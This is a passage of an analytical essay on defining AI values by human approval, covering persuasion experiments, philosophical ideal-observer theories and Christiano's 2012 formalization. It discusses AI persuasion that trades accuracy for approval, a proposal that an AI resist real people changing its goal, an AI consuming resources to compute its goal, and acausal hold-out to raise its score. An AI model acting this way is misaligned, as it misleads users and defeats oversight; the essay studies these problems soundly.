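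The experiments also included a small search for replies that would win approval. At each turn, one model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With openly available models, this selection added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With commercial models, it added only about 0.6 points to persuasion.

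Automated fact-checking, which the team validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell to 62% when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

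The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its accuracy dropped but it became no more persuasive. The number of claims, true or false, predicted persuasiveness. Perhaps a model pushed to make more claims runs short of true ones.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since been coached.

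That looks like the overwhelming kind of input, but the researchers point out another possible explanation. More claims also give each person a better chance of meeting an argument that matters to them, which is a legitimate way to persuade. People's inability to tell when the claims were false is more worrying. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with a person's sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

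The effect extended to small sums of real money. Given a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children, people who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more than a control group, and people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers found no detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

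Opinions about people may be harder to shift than opinions about policy. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe a study in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point in the 2025 experiments, although *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that estimates of its effect differ across other studies. The same paper notes that persuasion experiments haven't tracked how often models use manipulative cues, or whether those cues change what people believe. Without those measurements, the results don't separate the effect of manipulation from that of fair argument. Fact-checkers could identify false claims, but there was no way to determine which participants had ended up with the wrong opinion.

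### Calling a verdict mistaken without an answer key

Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. Suppose the person approves after reading a case that a machine wrote to win approval. A fact-checker can find out whether endangered species live in the forest, but how much those species should count against new homes is a question of value, and there is no reference answer to check it against.

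Expert review also has a problem. An ecologist can correct the part about the species, but nobody has a record of right answers on the trade-off itself that would identify them as an expert. Whoever appoints the reviewers is therefore likely to choose people whose values already seem sound.

The person can still check for longer by reading the case again next week. The untimed readers in Wen and colleagues' study deserved more trust because the passage contained the answer and they had time to find it. But when someone changes their mind about the forest after a week, we need a further argument to show that the second verdict is better than the first. The same is true when persuasion fades over several months, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

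Later regret can also still be measured, since people can always be asked whether they regret a decision. This measure has the weakness that Sharma and colleagues encountered. It also fails if the machine's argument changed what the person cares about, because they will judge the decision by their new values and find nothing to regret.

These studies mostly show people approving ordinary flattery and error when they were hurried, pleased or short of information. They do not show a text that would fool a careful judge with plenty of time, access to the sources and a reason to be suspicious. Such a judge could have read the whole passage, run more tests on the program and checked the claims about policy. Several of OpenAI's testers sensed the problem without making such checks.

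This is only limited reassurance. The searches were weak compared with a maximiser. Meta's training repeatedly chose the best of four candidate replies, the persuasion experiments chose from 12 or 20, and Wen and colleagues used models far smaller than today's leading ones. Such studies also count an approval as mistaken only when a slower reader, a test suite or a member of staff exposes the mistake, so they would record a text that got past all of these checks as a success.

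Experimenters could avoid this problem by using tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. They could give judges unlimited time to assess programs whose faults only hidden tests reveal, then count the wrong verdicts that remain. They could not do this for the forest, because there is no hidden test for it.

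## Defining value by a judge in good conditions

In 2018 Wei Dai published an essay suggesting that people's values have adversarial examples, just as image classifiers do. Even an AI that sincerely wanted to help could run into them while working out what its user would like best. It might come up with pleasures that part of the user's mind can't resist, or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai thought a hostile AI would have an advantage over a protective one, because an attacker can easily check whether the target has adopted the intended values, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information.

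A reader asked what it could mean for values to be fooled. The reader argued that a classifier that labels a dog as a crab is wrong because people see a dog, but a person's values have no such outside standard unless there is an objective morality, in which case engineers should aim for that instead. Dai replied that our values probably "make sense" only in a small region of possible situations and behave randomly outside it. Dai wrote that it doesn't seem right to treat the random part as what someone really values.

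The reader also objected that every basic value is arbitrary in a sense, because a value that rests on another one isn't basic. The reader's other objection was that a person asked to compare two completely alien situations would probably shrug instead of ranking them at random. Dai more or less accepted this second point. Values seem to apply to our mental picture of a situation, so if it is too strange to picture, we don't evaluate it. A judge who gives no evaluation is fairly harmless, since a maximiser gains little from it. Situations that people picture confidently but wrongly are the dangerous ones. Dai's example was ineffective charities, which may exploit the part of the mind that estimates how much our actions help others.

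Dai compared values that a child learns about familiar situations with values caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain. Most people would trust the first kind more, and Dai thinks random extrapolations resemble the second. But growing up in one village instead of another is also an accident. To tell good origins from bad ones in ordinary cases, a person already needs some idea of what good values are like. Dai hoped that philosophical reasoning could supply that idea.

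Two AI safety researchers disagreed with Dai about how serious the problem is. Rohin Shah thought the analogy with classifiers was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and often know what they don't know. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai replied that intuition and reasoning check each other but can both be wrong in the same direction. Dai mentioned Nazism and cults as possible cases of people exploiting such weaknesses in others. Paul Christiano agreed that people behave badly on some inputs and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values, but doubted that the analogy added much to these points. Nobody in the exchange had measurements, and the experiments with altered pictures and flattering chatbots test situations very different from those Dai had in mind.

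### Would we know a bad case if we saw one?

Another reader posed a dilemma. If our values misfire in situations we can never identify, nobody can solve the problem. If we can identify those situations, then only part of our values misfires and our complete values never do, as when someone hooked on social media knows that it is bad for them. In that case, an AI that modelled people accurately would not misfire either.

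This treats the ability to identify a mistake as all or nothing, when it depends on who is looking and when. Suppose someone joins a cult at twenty, then recognizes the mistake and leaves at thirty. For ten years all their sincere answers on the subject were wrong, and an AI acting on their approval at twenty-five might have signed away their savings. The AI could have acted on a prediction of their verdict at thirty instead, but it would have needed a reason to prefer that verdict to the one at twenty-five. People also abandon sound beliefs for worse ones and think they are correcting a mistake.

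Sometimes only other people can see the problem, as with the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who still believed in conspiracies against them. An accurate model of such a user would reproduce the belief. A definition based on one judge's approval therefore leaves out what other people know that could correct it.

A person can also know that they are vulnerable without being able to identify a specific instance. Someone who makes bad decisions when grieving can resolve to sign nothing in the month after a funeral, even though each document will look reasonable at the time. They then avoid signing bad documents without having to work out which ones are bad, though they also miss some good offers. So the pessimistic half of the dilemma doesn't follow either.

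The remaining mistakes are those that nobody would recognise at any time or under any conditions, either individually or as a type. A definition built on human verdicts can't count these as mistakes, and the reader is right about them. For all other mistakes, the definition has to specify whose verdict counts and under what conditions.

### Idealised humans

Dai's own proposal was to use the verdicts of idealised humans. Such a human could be a detailed computer emulation of a person's brain, living among other emulated people in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual world. Manipulators in the physical world couldn't reach these people, and they wouldn't have to face anything strange before they were ready. The AI's ultimate goal would refer to whatever they settled on after reflection.

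Running such a world would take too much computing power, so the AI would begin by learning from actual people to estimate what the idealised ones would say. If the actual people later became corrupted, a sufficiently powerful AI could stop relying on them and work out the idealised verdict directly. Dai accepted the uncomfortable consequence that the AI should resist any attempt by real people to change its ultimate goal, because they might already be corrupt in a way it can't detect. If the builders described the idealised people badly, no living person could correct the error.

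Vladimir Slepnev, another participant, distrusted reflection itself because he thought it leads people in different and dangerous directions. In his view, gut feeling stops someone whose grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people. Dai replied with a case where gut feeling gives little guidance. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. May the player switch it off, and does it matter whether the player saves the game first or an identical copy is running elsewhere? Refusing to switch it off isn't automatically safe, because it could waste resources that would do more good in another use. Dai later suggested using intuition and reflection as checks on each other, which seems sensible but leaves open which to follow when they conflict.

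Shah first objected that the idealised people would be too far removed from the experiences they were judging. He cited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind when he underwent it. Christiano answered that idealised people can choose any experience they believe would improve their views, and Shah withdrew the objection. But they have to choose before having the experience, and someone who is sure that waterboarding is mild has little reason to try it. Some experiences, such as using heroin, also change a person's views without improving them.

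Christiano accepted that idealising a person can also distort their verdicts in ways that are hard to avoid. Slepnev had pointed out that an emulated person might work out that they were probably in a simulation and behave differently, and Dai that a selfish emulated person might look after themselves instead of the original person.

A further comment in the discussion was that the emulated people judge better because of where they live and what can't reach them. They are no wiser than anyone else, and outside that environment they would be as easy to mislead as we are. The proposal therefore depends on how the environment is described, and a machine can't apply words like "safe" and "supportive" without some grasp of what is good for people.

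### Ideal observers and dispositions to value

Philosophers have worked on a definition of this shape for much longer:

x is good if and only if a suitable judge in suitable conditions would approve of x.

Two people can accept this sentence and disagree about why it is true. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains, Socrates and Euthyphro agree in Plato's dialogue that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is pious, while Euthyphro thinks it is pious because they love it. If Socrates is right, a good judge reliably detects something that was already there. On Euthyphro's view, the judge's response makes the thing good, and the definition has to pick out the right judge without mentioning goodness.

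In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed an ideal observer. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, is "omnipercipient" (roughly, able to picture every fact vividly), and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent, and otherwise normal. Firth limited the observer's knowledge to nonmoral facts because including moral facts would make the definition circular.

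Firth's list, though not written with machines in mind, deals with every kind of bad input described at the start. Flattery would not sway a dispassionate observer with no interests of their own. An observer who knows all the physics and where the hand is would not be fooled by invented physics or a hand in front of the camera, and could follow a 9,000-page contract without strain. But nobody knows what such a being would approve of. All the human verdicts we have came from people with limited knowledge who could picture only a few things at a time, so compared with what they judged, everything the ideal observer considers is out-of-distribution. The definition relies on the phrase "normal in all other respects" to give ordinary human feeling to a mind that has almost nothing else in common with ours. That mind might be overcome with pity, or it might have stopped caring.

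At a symposium in 1989, three philosophers presented theories that stay closer to actual people. These theories are called dispositional because they define value by how people are disposed to respond, as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. David Lewis, in his symposium paper *Dispositional theories of value* (reissued as Lewis, 2009), counts a thing of the right kind as a value when we would come to value it under ideal conditions. He then asks what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

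For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who desires a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. This definition would help exclude some of the approval won by flattery, since people who enjoy a flattering chatbot may not want to enjoy it. Lewis's ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, in which a person imagines as vividly and thoroughly as they can what it would be like for the thing to be real. This requires much less than omniscience. But people need material to imagine from, and whoever supplies the descriptions can influence what they picture.

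Mark Johnston's paper introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts tied to people's responses in this way. On his own account, a thing is valuable if practical reason supports valuing it. Johnston could accept some circularity because he wanted to show how two concepts fit together, not to replace one with the other. An engineer who has to tell a machine which responses count can't accept that circularity. In the third paper, Smith (1989) offered a dispositional theory of rightness, which he thought was best understood as derived from a theory of value such as Lewis's.

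Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes nonconvergence, or disagreement in people's responses, as a recurring problem for all these theories. If something counts as a value when it would draw a certain response from us, it is unclear whether it still counts when it would draw that response from only some of us. An approval function avoids this problem by naming one judge, but then everyone else is subject to that judge's verdicts.

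### Wright's test, with colour as the model

The philosopher Crispin Wright worked out what a definition of this kind must achieve to show that judgements settle the facts. He started with colour, where the idea is most plausible. In a first attempt at a definition, a thing is red if and only if a person would judge it red in good conditions. Johnston had noticed a problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a red chameleon sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. Judging its colour requires light, but when someone turns on the light, the chameleon turns green to match the carpet. People in good conditions would therefore judge it green, although it is red in the dark.

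Wright's solution was to move the conditions to the front. If C stands for the good conditions and S for the person, then

C → (x is red ↔ S judges that x is red)

This means that whenever the conditions hold, the thing is red exactly when S judges it red. It doesn't cover the chameleon in the dark. Values, like the chameleon's color, can change when the conditions for judging them are set up. For example, someone who spends a month considering whether they still love their husband may change how they feel by doing so.

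Wright's form does not settle what is valuable where C fails. This matters for an approval function, which has a value for every input, including inputs that would ruin the judge's judgment. A builder who adopted Wright's form would accept verdicts only where C holds, and could tell the machine to avoid inputs where it doesn't. C would then be an exclusion condition, and a very good one if anyone could write it down.

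Wright sets four requirements. Anyone who has the concept must be able to see that the formula is true just by thinking about it. The conditions must have real content, which rules out "whatever it takes to judge correctly". They must not presuppose any of the facts that the judgement is supposed to settle. There must also be no better explanation of why the formula meets the other three requirements. People's judgements about their own pain fail the fourth requirement. People can't be wrong about whether they are in pain, but that is because they feel it directly, not because their judgement creates the pain.

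Definitions by approval break the second requirement most often. Anyone can make the formula true for shape by defining the conditions as whatever leads to correct judgements of shape. It is then certain that a thing is square if and only if a person would judge it square in those conditions, but this doesn't help anyone work out which things are square.

For colour, Wright can spell out the conditions. The surface must be in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light like that found outdoors, out of the shade, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must know which object to judge, look at it attentively, have normal eyesight, be thinking clearly, understand the colour word, and have no doubts about any of this. "Normal" here means statistically usual. A technician could check the light with a meter, and an optician could compare the observer's eyes with other people's,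 without knowing the object's colour. Wright prefers ordinary conditions to ideal ones because descriptions of ideal conditions tend to amount to "whatever it takes". Christiano also appeals to "completely normal conditions" in a later proposal.

Shape fails in two ways. People often need to see an object from several sides to judge its shape, and the object has to keep that shape while they move around it. A condition requiring this would presuppose facts about the object's shape. Wright suggests avoiding this problem by placing several observers around the object at once. But measurement also overrules looking, and nobody can know just by thinking about squares that careful looking will give the same result as measuring.

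### The same test for value

Wright's moral example is the judgement that Jones's remark was culpably insensitive. The judge has to examine Jones's motives, the remark's consequences and those Jones could have foreseen. They must make no mistakes of logic or nonmoral fact, consider everything morally relevant and pay full attention. A careful, well-informed but callous person could meet these conditions, so Wright adds that the judge must be a morally suitable subject, someone who "accepts the right moral principles" or has the right intuitions or sentiments.

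The formula fails with that clause, because nobody can check whether a judge accepts the right principles without already knowing some moral facts, which the judge's verdicts were supposed to settle. The clause also nearly guarantees a correct answer whatever else is true. Requiring the judge to consider everything morally relevant has a similar flaw, because somebody has to say what is relevant. Wright concludes that comparing values to colours is a mistake. He doesn't think values are like shapes either, since shape is connected to size, position and motion in ways that have no parallel in morality.

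Firth's list contains no moral words, so it seems to avoid Wright's problem, but its plausibility depends on what "normal" means. If it means statistically usual, the ideal observer in a society that enjoys public executions would be an extremely well-informed person who enjoys them. If it means having decent human feelings, Wright's problem returns, because "decent" is a moral word. Firth could reply that full and vivid knowledge of the victims' suffering would put anyone off executions. That may be true, but it is a prediction about people, and nobody can establish it just by thinking about the meaning of "wrong".

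A builder could also avoid moral words by naming the judge. Suppose a remark is defined as insensitive if and only if Jones's aunt Margaret would say so after a good night's sleep. Anyone can check that the judge is Margaret and that she has slept, so the conditions have content and presuppose nothing about insensitivity. But the definition now fails Wright's first requirement instead, because thinking about insensitivity can't show that it is whatever Margaret says it is. Definitions of good behaviour by one person's approval generally have the same problem. They can be precise and non-circular without guaranteeing that what they define is good.

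Another worry about defining anything by people's responses is that the responses may change. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Blackburn points out that if everyone came to think it permissible to mistreat animals, that would not make it permissible, and everyone would have become worse. Defenders of the colour theory answer a similar worry by tying the definition to people as they actually are. On that definition, ripe tomatoes would still be red if everyone became colour-blind tomorrow, because the definition refers to the eyesight people have today.

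Approval can be defined the same way, by reference to the judge as they are at a fixed time. A machine then gains nothing by changing the judge's character later. But the definition also preserves whatever the judge gets wrong at that time, and it doesn't limit what the judge might be shown. The lack of a limit is the more serious problem if the machine picks the input.

### Ruling out self-deception

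Wright faced a problem more like manipulation when he discussed intentions. People usually know what they intend, so perhaps, when a person understands the concepts involved, is attentive and is not deceiving themselves, they intend to go shopping if and only if they judge that they do. The condition about self-deception is another "whatever it takes" condition, because no finite list covers the ways in which people deceive themselves, and excluding them all amounts to excluding every way of being wrong. A rule that the judge must be free from manipulation has the same defect, unless it defines manipulation without mentioning wrong answers.

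Wright responds by dropping the condition from the formula and presuming that it holds. In everyday life we take people at their word about what they intend unless their behaviour gives us a reason not to. If someone says they mean to give up smoking but keeps buying cigarettes, we no longer take them at their word. The formula is no longer certain, but it is reasonable to believe it unless there is evidence against it.

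The remedy may apply too widely. Miller (2009), in *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention*, argues that it would also show that judgements settle the facts about shape, although Wright's account starts from the assumption that they settle the facts about colour but not shape.

A more practical objection applies when a machine selects the judge's inputs. The presumption of innocence is reasonable for everyday intentions because self-deception about them is fairly uncommon and usually shows in what people do. Neither the rarity nor the visible signs can be assumed when a system searches for whatever wins approval. Skilful manipulation is then more likely, and if concealment raises approval, the search will favour inputs that leave no evidence of manipulation.

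### Dispositions to make mistakes

Every definition so far relies on what a judge is disposed to say. In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke questions whether dispositions can set a standard of correctness at all. Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person always meant "quus", a function that matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past answers fit both functions. The obvious reply is that the person was disposed to say 125 all along, and so meant addition.

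Kripke had two objections to this reply. First, addition covers infinitely many sums, but a person's brain and life are finite, so their dispositions can't cover them all. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes, and someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit can still mean addition by "plus". A disposition only shows how a person will answer, not how they should answer given what the word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* add that Kripke was presenting the argument as it struck him, without endorsing it.

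The question applies to desires as well as words. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* explains, some things satisfy a desire and others don't. If a person wants one particular brand of cigar, smoking a different brand doesn't satisfy that desire. An argument that dispositions can't fix what "plus" means may therefore also show that they can't fix what counts as getting what one wants.

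Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, surveys the debate and thinks the first objection weak. A physicist can say how an ideal gas would behave without knowing everything else that would be true if such gases existed, so perhaps we can also say what a person would answer with more time and memory. However, Boghossian warns that only some idealisations tell us about the creature we started with, and nobody has a systematic account of which ones do. For example, a much bigger and faster tortoise would overtake a hare, but that doesn't show that tortoises can outrun hares. An observer who knows everything may be as drastic an idealisation as that tortoise.

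Boghossian takes the second objection more seriously. A person who calls horses "horse" will also say "horse" on seeing a cow that looks enough like a horse on a dark night. If the word means whatever the person is disposed to apply it to, it means "horse or cow", and the person was right about the cow. On that theory nobody could ever misapply a word. Approval functions have the same problem, because if value is whatever the judge approves, an input that fools the judge into approving it counts as valuable.

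Consulting more people helps only against mistakes that vary from one person to the next. If one person can mistake the cow for a horse, Boghossian asks, what is to prevent 17,000 people just like them from doing the same? Many mistakes are systematic, because the same bad light, clever disguise or conjuring trick misleads everyone with similar eyes and brains.

### Boghossian's argument about good conditions

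The natural repair is to count only what people say when conditions are good. Some philosophers have tried to use biology to define good conditions as those in which the mind works as evolution shaped it to. Fred Dretske chose the conditions in which the person first learned the word. For a judge, that would mean trusting verdicts on inputs like those on which the judge learned to give them. But a child who learned "horse" in a sunny field would also have said "horse" if someone had led in a well-disguised cow, so the conditions of learning don't rule out error unless the teachers do.

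Boghossian argues that no repair of this type can work for meaning. The theorist needs conditions O such that, for a person S and a concept R,

O → (if S judges that x is R, then x is R)

The theorist must specify an O that rules out every mistake, and must describe it without using notions such as meaning and belief, because the theory is trying to explain those notions. Boghossian claims that nobody can do both.

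In his example, a man called Neil sees a currawong, a black and white Australian bird, and thinks it is a magpie. Neil could make this mistake even with perfect eyesight in perfect light. He might believe that magpies look like this, that the only birds in the area are magpies, or that whatever the Pope says is true and the Pope has declared this bird a magpie. With suitable background beliefs, almost anything can lead a person to conclude almost anything. Good conditions would therefore have to exclude every set of beliefs that could lead Neil from a currawong to "magpie", and there seems to be no end to them. To exclude them all, the theorist would need to say in physical terms what it is to have a belief with a certain content, which would already require the theory of meaning that the conditions were meant to provide.

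The argument is strong against its target, although not everyone accepts it. In a joint symposium, Alan Weir tries to restore the credibility of an approach based on behaviour, while Alexander Miller takes up Boghossian's reasoning. In a later chapter, Boghossian described his 1989 conclusion as limited: facts about the content of thoughts resist explanation in purely natural terms, but that doesn't show that there are no such facts.

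Less of this carries over to a definition of value by approval than it first seems, because the builder doesn't have to explain meaning or belief from scratch. A rule that the judge must have no false beliefs about nonmoral matters would deal with the Pope and the magpies, and it uses no judgement about what is good. Firth relies on the same division between moral and nonmoral matters. The rule would be very hard to enforce, since someone would have to know what the judge believes and which of those beliefs are false, but that wouldn't make it circular.

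The argument also applies to mistakes that involve values. A person's background principles can lead them to call a cruel plan "good" as easily as Neil's beliefs led him to call a currawong a "magpie". They may think that suffering builds character, or that people in another country matter less. There is also no end to the bad principles a builder would have to exclude, and the only short description that covers them all is that they lead to wrong verdicts.

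### Settling disagreements in practice

Philip Pettit thinks this demand for a list rests on a misunderstanding of how people acquire the idea of good conditions. People have habits of using the word "red" and of correcting one another, and nobody learns the word by studying a formula that lists the conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that the formula "belongs to us theorists, not to the participants". Because of these habits, he calls his view "ethocentric", from a Greek word for habit or custom.

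People correct their responses when those responses clash. Two people in a shop disagree about whether a coat is black or navy, so they carry it to the window, where both see navy. They blame the lamp, and after a few such episodes they stop trusting colours seen under shop lamps. They have discovered a bad condition without first defining a good one. One person's responses can also clash, as when a coat that looked black last night looks navy this morning. Favourable conditions are those that remain once people have learned to discount the factors that explain their disagreements. A theorist can describe this practice without knowing in advance which factors people will learn to discount.

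This is a good answer to Boghossian's cow. All 17,000 people make the same mistake at night, but in the morning they disagree with their earlier judgement and learn to distrust what they see in dark fields. Neil will eventually argue with someone who knows birds. The practice also extends to value to some degree. People have learned to discount decisions they make when drunk, enraged or in love, without first needing a definition of good judgement.

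But the practice starts only when someone notices a clash, so it can't correct an error that affects everyone and doesn't wear off. Such errors may be rare for everyday objects, because people see them again from new angles and in better light, and no one is selecting the objects for their power to mislead. A maximiser may in effect be doing that. An input that every judge approves on every occasion scores higher than one that people later argue about, so the search favours the errors that Pettit's practice would miss. The machine may also take part in the discussion that settles a disagreement. Arguments that stay convincing however often people examine them are also a problem for several of the later proposals.

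People who disagree about the colour of a coat agree on how to settle the question, which is to look at the coat by a window. Two people who disagree about clearing a forest for houses may not share such a test. One may want the other to walk in the forest, while the other suggests visiting families on the waiting list for a home. Each will discount a verdict formed after the outing the other proposed. They might come to agree, but an observer couldn't tell whether they did so only because one of them was tired or outnumbered.

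### Why improve the judge at all?

In 2005 David Enoch asked why ideal conditions should matter, a question that applies to every theory in this family. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to prefer a working watch, because the time is a fact that a broken watch gets wrong. People who think that value exists independently of our responses can likewise prefer sober and well-informed judges because they are better at detecting it. But those who think that our responses make things valuable can't use this reason, because on their view the judge has no independent value to detect. It is then unclear why the response of a tired, flattered or misinformed person should create less value.

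Defenders of idealising could say that it gives more believable results, since nobody thinks poison is good for a person who wrongly believes it is medicine. Enoch finds this unsatisfying because it adjusts the theory to match the judgements about value that the theory was supposed to explain. The engineers in the grasping experiment had better grounds for calling a judgement mistaken, because they knew where the hand was.

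A better reply is that some idealisation only ensures that the response is about the right thing. A person who drinks poison believing it to be medicine wanted medicine. Correcting the belief respects that want without requiring anyone to decide whether it is a good one. This justifies giving the judge accurate information about what a plan would do, but not making the judge calmer, more impartial or kinder, because an angry person who knows all the facts may be angry about the right thing.

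Defenders of idealisation can also appeal to the judge's own standards. Most people don't want their drunken decisions to count, so excluding them follows the judge's wishes instead of correcting them. This is probably the best reason for idealising available to a builder who doesn't believe in a separate standard of value. But the judge has to state those standards as they are now, and people make rules about the kinds of bad judgement they have met, which include drunkenness but not forms of persuasion that don't exist yet.

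## A human judge sealed off from the machine: Christiano's 2012 definition

Wei Dai's proposal relied on words such as "safe" and "supportive" to describe where the idealised humans live. Six years earlier, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) had tried to avoid such words. Its definition refers only to recordings of a person, a rule for comparing computer programs, and an imaginary computer. Together these define a single number, which an AI in the real world tries to make as large as possible.

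The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Indirect normativity* defines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term as specifying an AI's values by pointing to something else, such as what a rational agent would value in ideal conditions. Christiano thought his 2012 definition was the first exact goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without further restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, the post that introduced the idea to the forum LessWrong, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that people could at least state their objections precisely. People went on to raise many objections.

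### From recordings to a number

The builders choose one person and record them in great detail, for example with brain scans. Call the recordings D. Many computer programs would reproduce D, and the definition uses the simplest:

H = the shortest program that reproduces D

Nobody has to carry out this search. The critical essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)", which is definite even though nobody will ever count them.

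The rule selects the shortest program that fits the recordings because a program could fit them just by storing D and replaying it, which would not predict what the person would do next. With enough recordings, a program that works the way the person's brain works should be shorter than one that stores everything. Christiano has argued that minds are delicate, so a model with a small mistake soon makes bad predictions and further recordings quickly rule it out.

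The recordings come from ordinary days, but the definition uses H in very unusual situations. Two programs could both match every recording yet give different predictions of what the person would think after a century of study. Christiano later described a stranger danger. A very short program might simulate an entire universe and read D off one spot in it. If anyone in that universe knew about the readout, they could supply accurate data until the recordings ended and whatever they liked afterwards. H would then not be a model of the person, however carefully the judge's surroundings were controlled.

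The next ingredient, T, is a computer with no limits on speed or memory. T is easy to specify because it only has to be defined, not built. Christiano suggested using the standard definition of a Turing machine (an idealised computer), or Python with unlimited memory. The definition connects H to T so that the simulated person, who is the judge, can type programs and see the results.

If the judge runs a program that never finishes, the terminal hangs and the number never arrives. A rule could stop any program after, say, a million years of computing. But Christiano wanted the judge eventually to be able to run programs for any length of time, and no general rule can distinguish a program that runs for a very long time from one that never finishes. A commenter proposed stipulating that T can tell them apart, which is legitimate because T is an imaginary computer, but makes T harder for the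 AI to reason about.

The judge thinks for as long as they like, and at the end returns a number, U. The AI in the real world picks the action a with the highest expected value of U given a:

choose a to maximise E[U | a]

U is a fixed mathematical quantity, but it can still depend on the AI's actions. With unlimited computing power, the judge can use T to simulate worlds until they find Earth, see what the AI does there, and base the number on that. When the AI decides how to act, it is therefore also deciding what the judge will find. Christiano noted that the simulated people could even watch the AI reasoning about them while they decided how to reward it.

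### Acting on a number nobody can compute

Neither the AI nor people can work out U exactly, and Christiano didn't expect the AI to. But people can be fairly sure that almost any judge would give a low score to a world full of torture. If the AI can reason as well as people, it should reach the same conclusion and avoid torture.

A commenter challenged that "if" with a variation. Suppose the builders replace the recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the recordings that nobody can reverse in practice. With unlimited computing, a search could still recover the recordings, so the definition picks out the same judge and the same number. The builders know whose brain they scanned and still expect torture to score badly, but an AI that had only the formula would have no idea whose brain it was or how torture would score. So an AI doesn't automatically know whatever we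 know about U, even when the formula determines it.

Christiano argued that the AI could notice that people are good at predicting people, and then use their understanding or ask them. The commenter doubted that an AI with modest computing power could form a usable model of a person, or could ask the right questions of people who can't define torture formally.

Another worry was that the AI, before it understood its goal, might use up the universe as computing material to find out what U is. Another participant thought that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over the world would also see that it should do so gently. That seems plausible once the AI has realised that the formula involves a human, but before then the formula gives it no particular reason to be gentle.

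These problems with using the definition would remain even if the judge's verdict were perfect. The definition is more interesting for how it handles imperfect verdicts.

### A box with the human inside

The AI cannot show the judge a flattering letter, a staged picture or anything else, because the simulated room has no camera pointed at the real world and no line for incoming messages. In the earlier notation, the machine never searches the set of inputs X. The formula fixes where the judge starts, and from then on the judge chooses what to look at.

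A builder could also enforce this without judging what is good, because a mathematician could check whether the formula takes input from the outside AI by looking at how it is put together. That makes "no input from the outside AI" a clearer exclusion condition than "free from manipulation".

A commenter on the 2012 post described the arrangement as a reverse AI-box problem. In the usual version, people keep a dangerous AI on an isolated computer and worry that it will persuade them to let it out. Here the human is in the box, and the AI must be kept out. The commenter concluded that the simulated judge should take no input and hand over the result blindly.

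Christiano agreed only up to a point. Once the people inside were powerful enough, he wrote, they would let the AI in, because that is how they control it. This follows from how U works, since the number can depend on what the AI does only if the judge looks at the AI. Once the judge looks, the judge sees everything the AI does in the simulated copy of Earth, and the AI has chosen all of it with the judge's rating in mind. The seal therefore protects the judge only during the period of preparation, which could be very long.

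The judge could avoid looking by returning a rule for scoring worlds instead of a score. The commenter who described the reversed box preferred something like this, and distinguished between the AI affecting its score, which is the purpose of having one, and the AI affecting the people who write the rule, which it must not do. But the rule has to rate every world the AI might bring about, including worlds its writers never imagined, and the AI will search for the one rated highest. The rule's writers face the same problem as the engineers with their backflip formula, though with much more time and better equipment.

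### Influence without a message

The AI might not even have to wait until the judge looks. A commenter in the same discussion worried that it could exercise "acausal" control, meaning influence that works through one party's prediction of another, without any signal between them. The commenter at first thought this was a strong argument against the whole approach.

Suppose the judge plans to give 1.0 for an excellent world and 0.3 for a mediocre one. Before settling on these scores, the judge uses T to predict how the AI will respond. The judge predicts that the AI will do nothing useful under this plan, but will deliver a mediocre world if mediocre worlds get 1.0. A judge who believes this may decide that a mediocre world is better than nothing and raise its score to 1.0. An AI that considered only the ordinary effects of its actions would never hold out like this, because doing so would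 forfeit a good score. An AI that considered how the judge's predictions of it affect the score might find that holding out raises its score.

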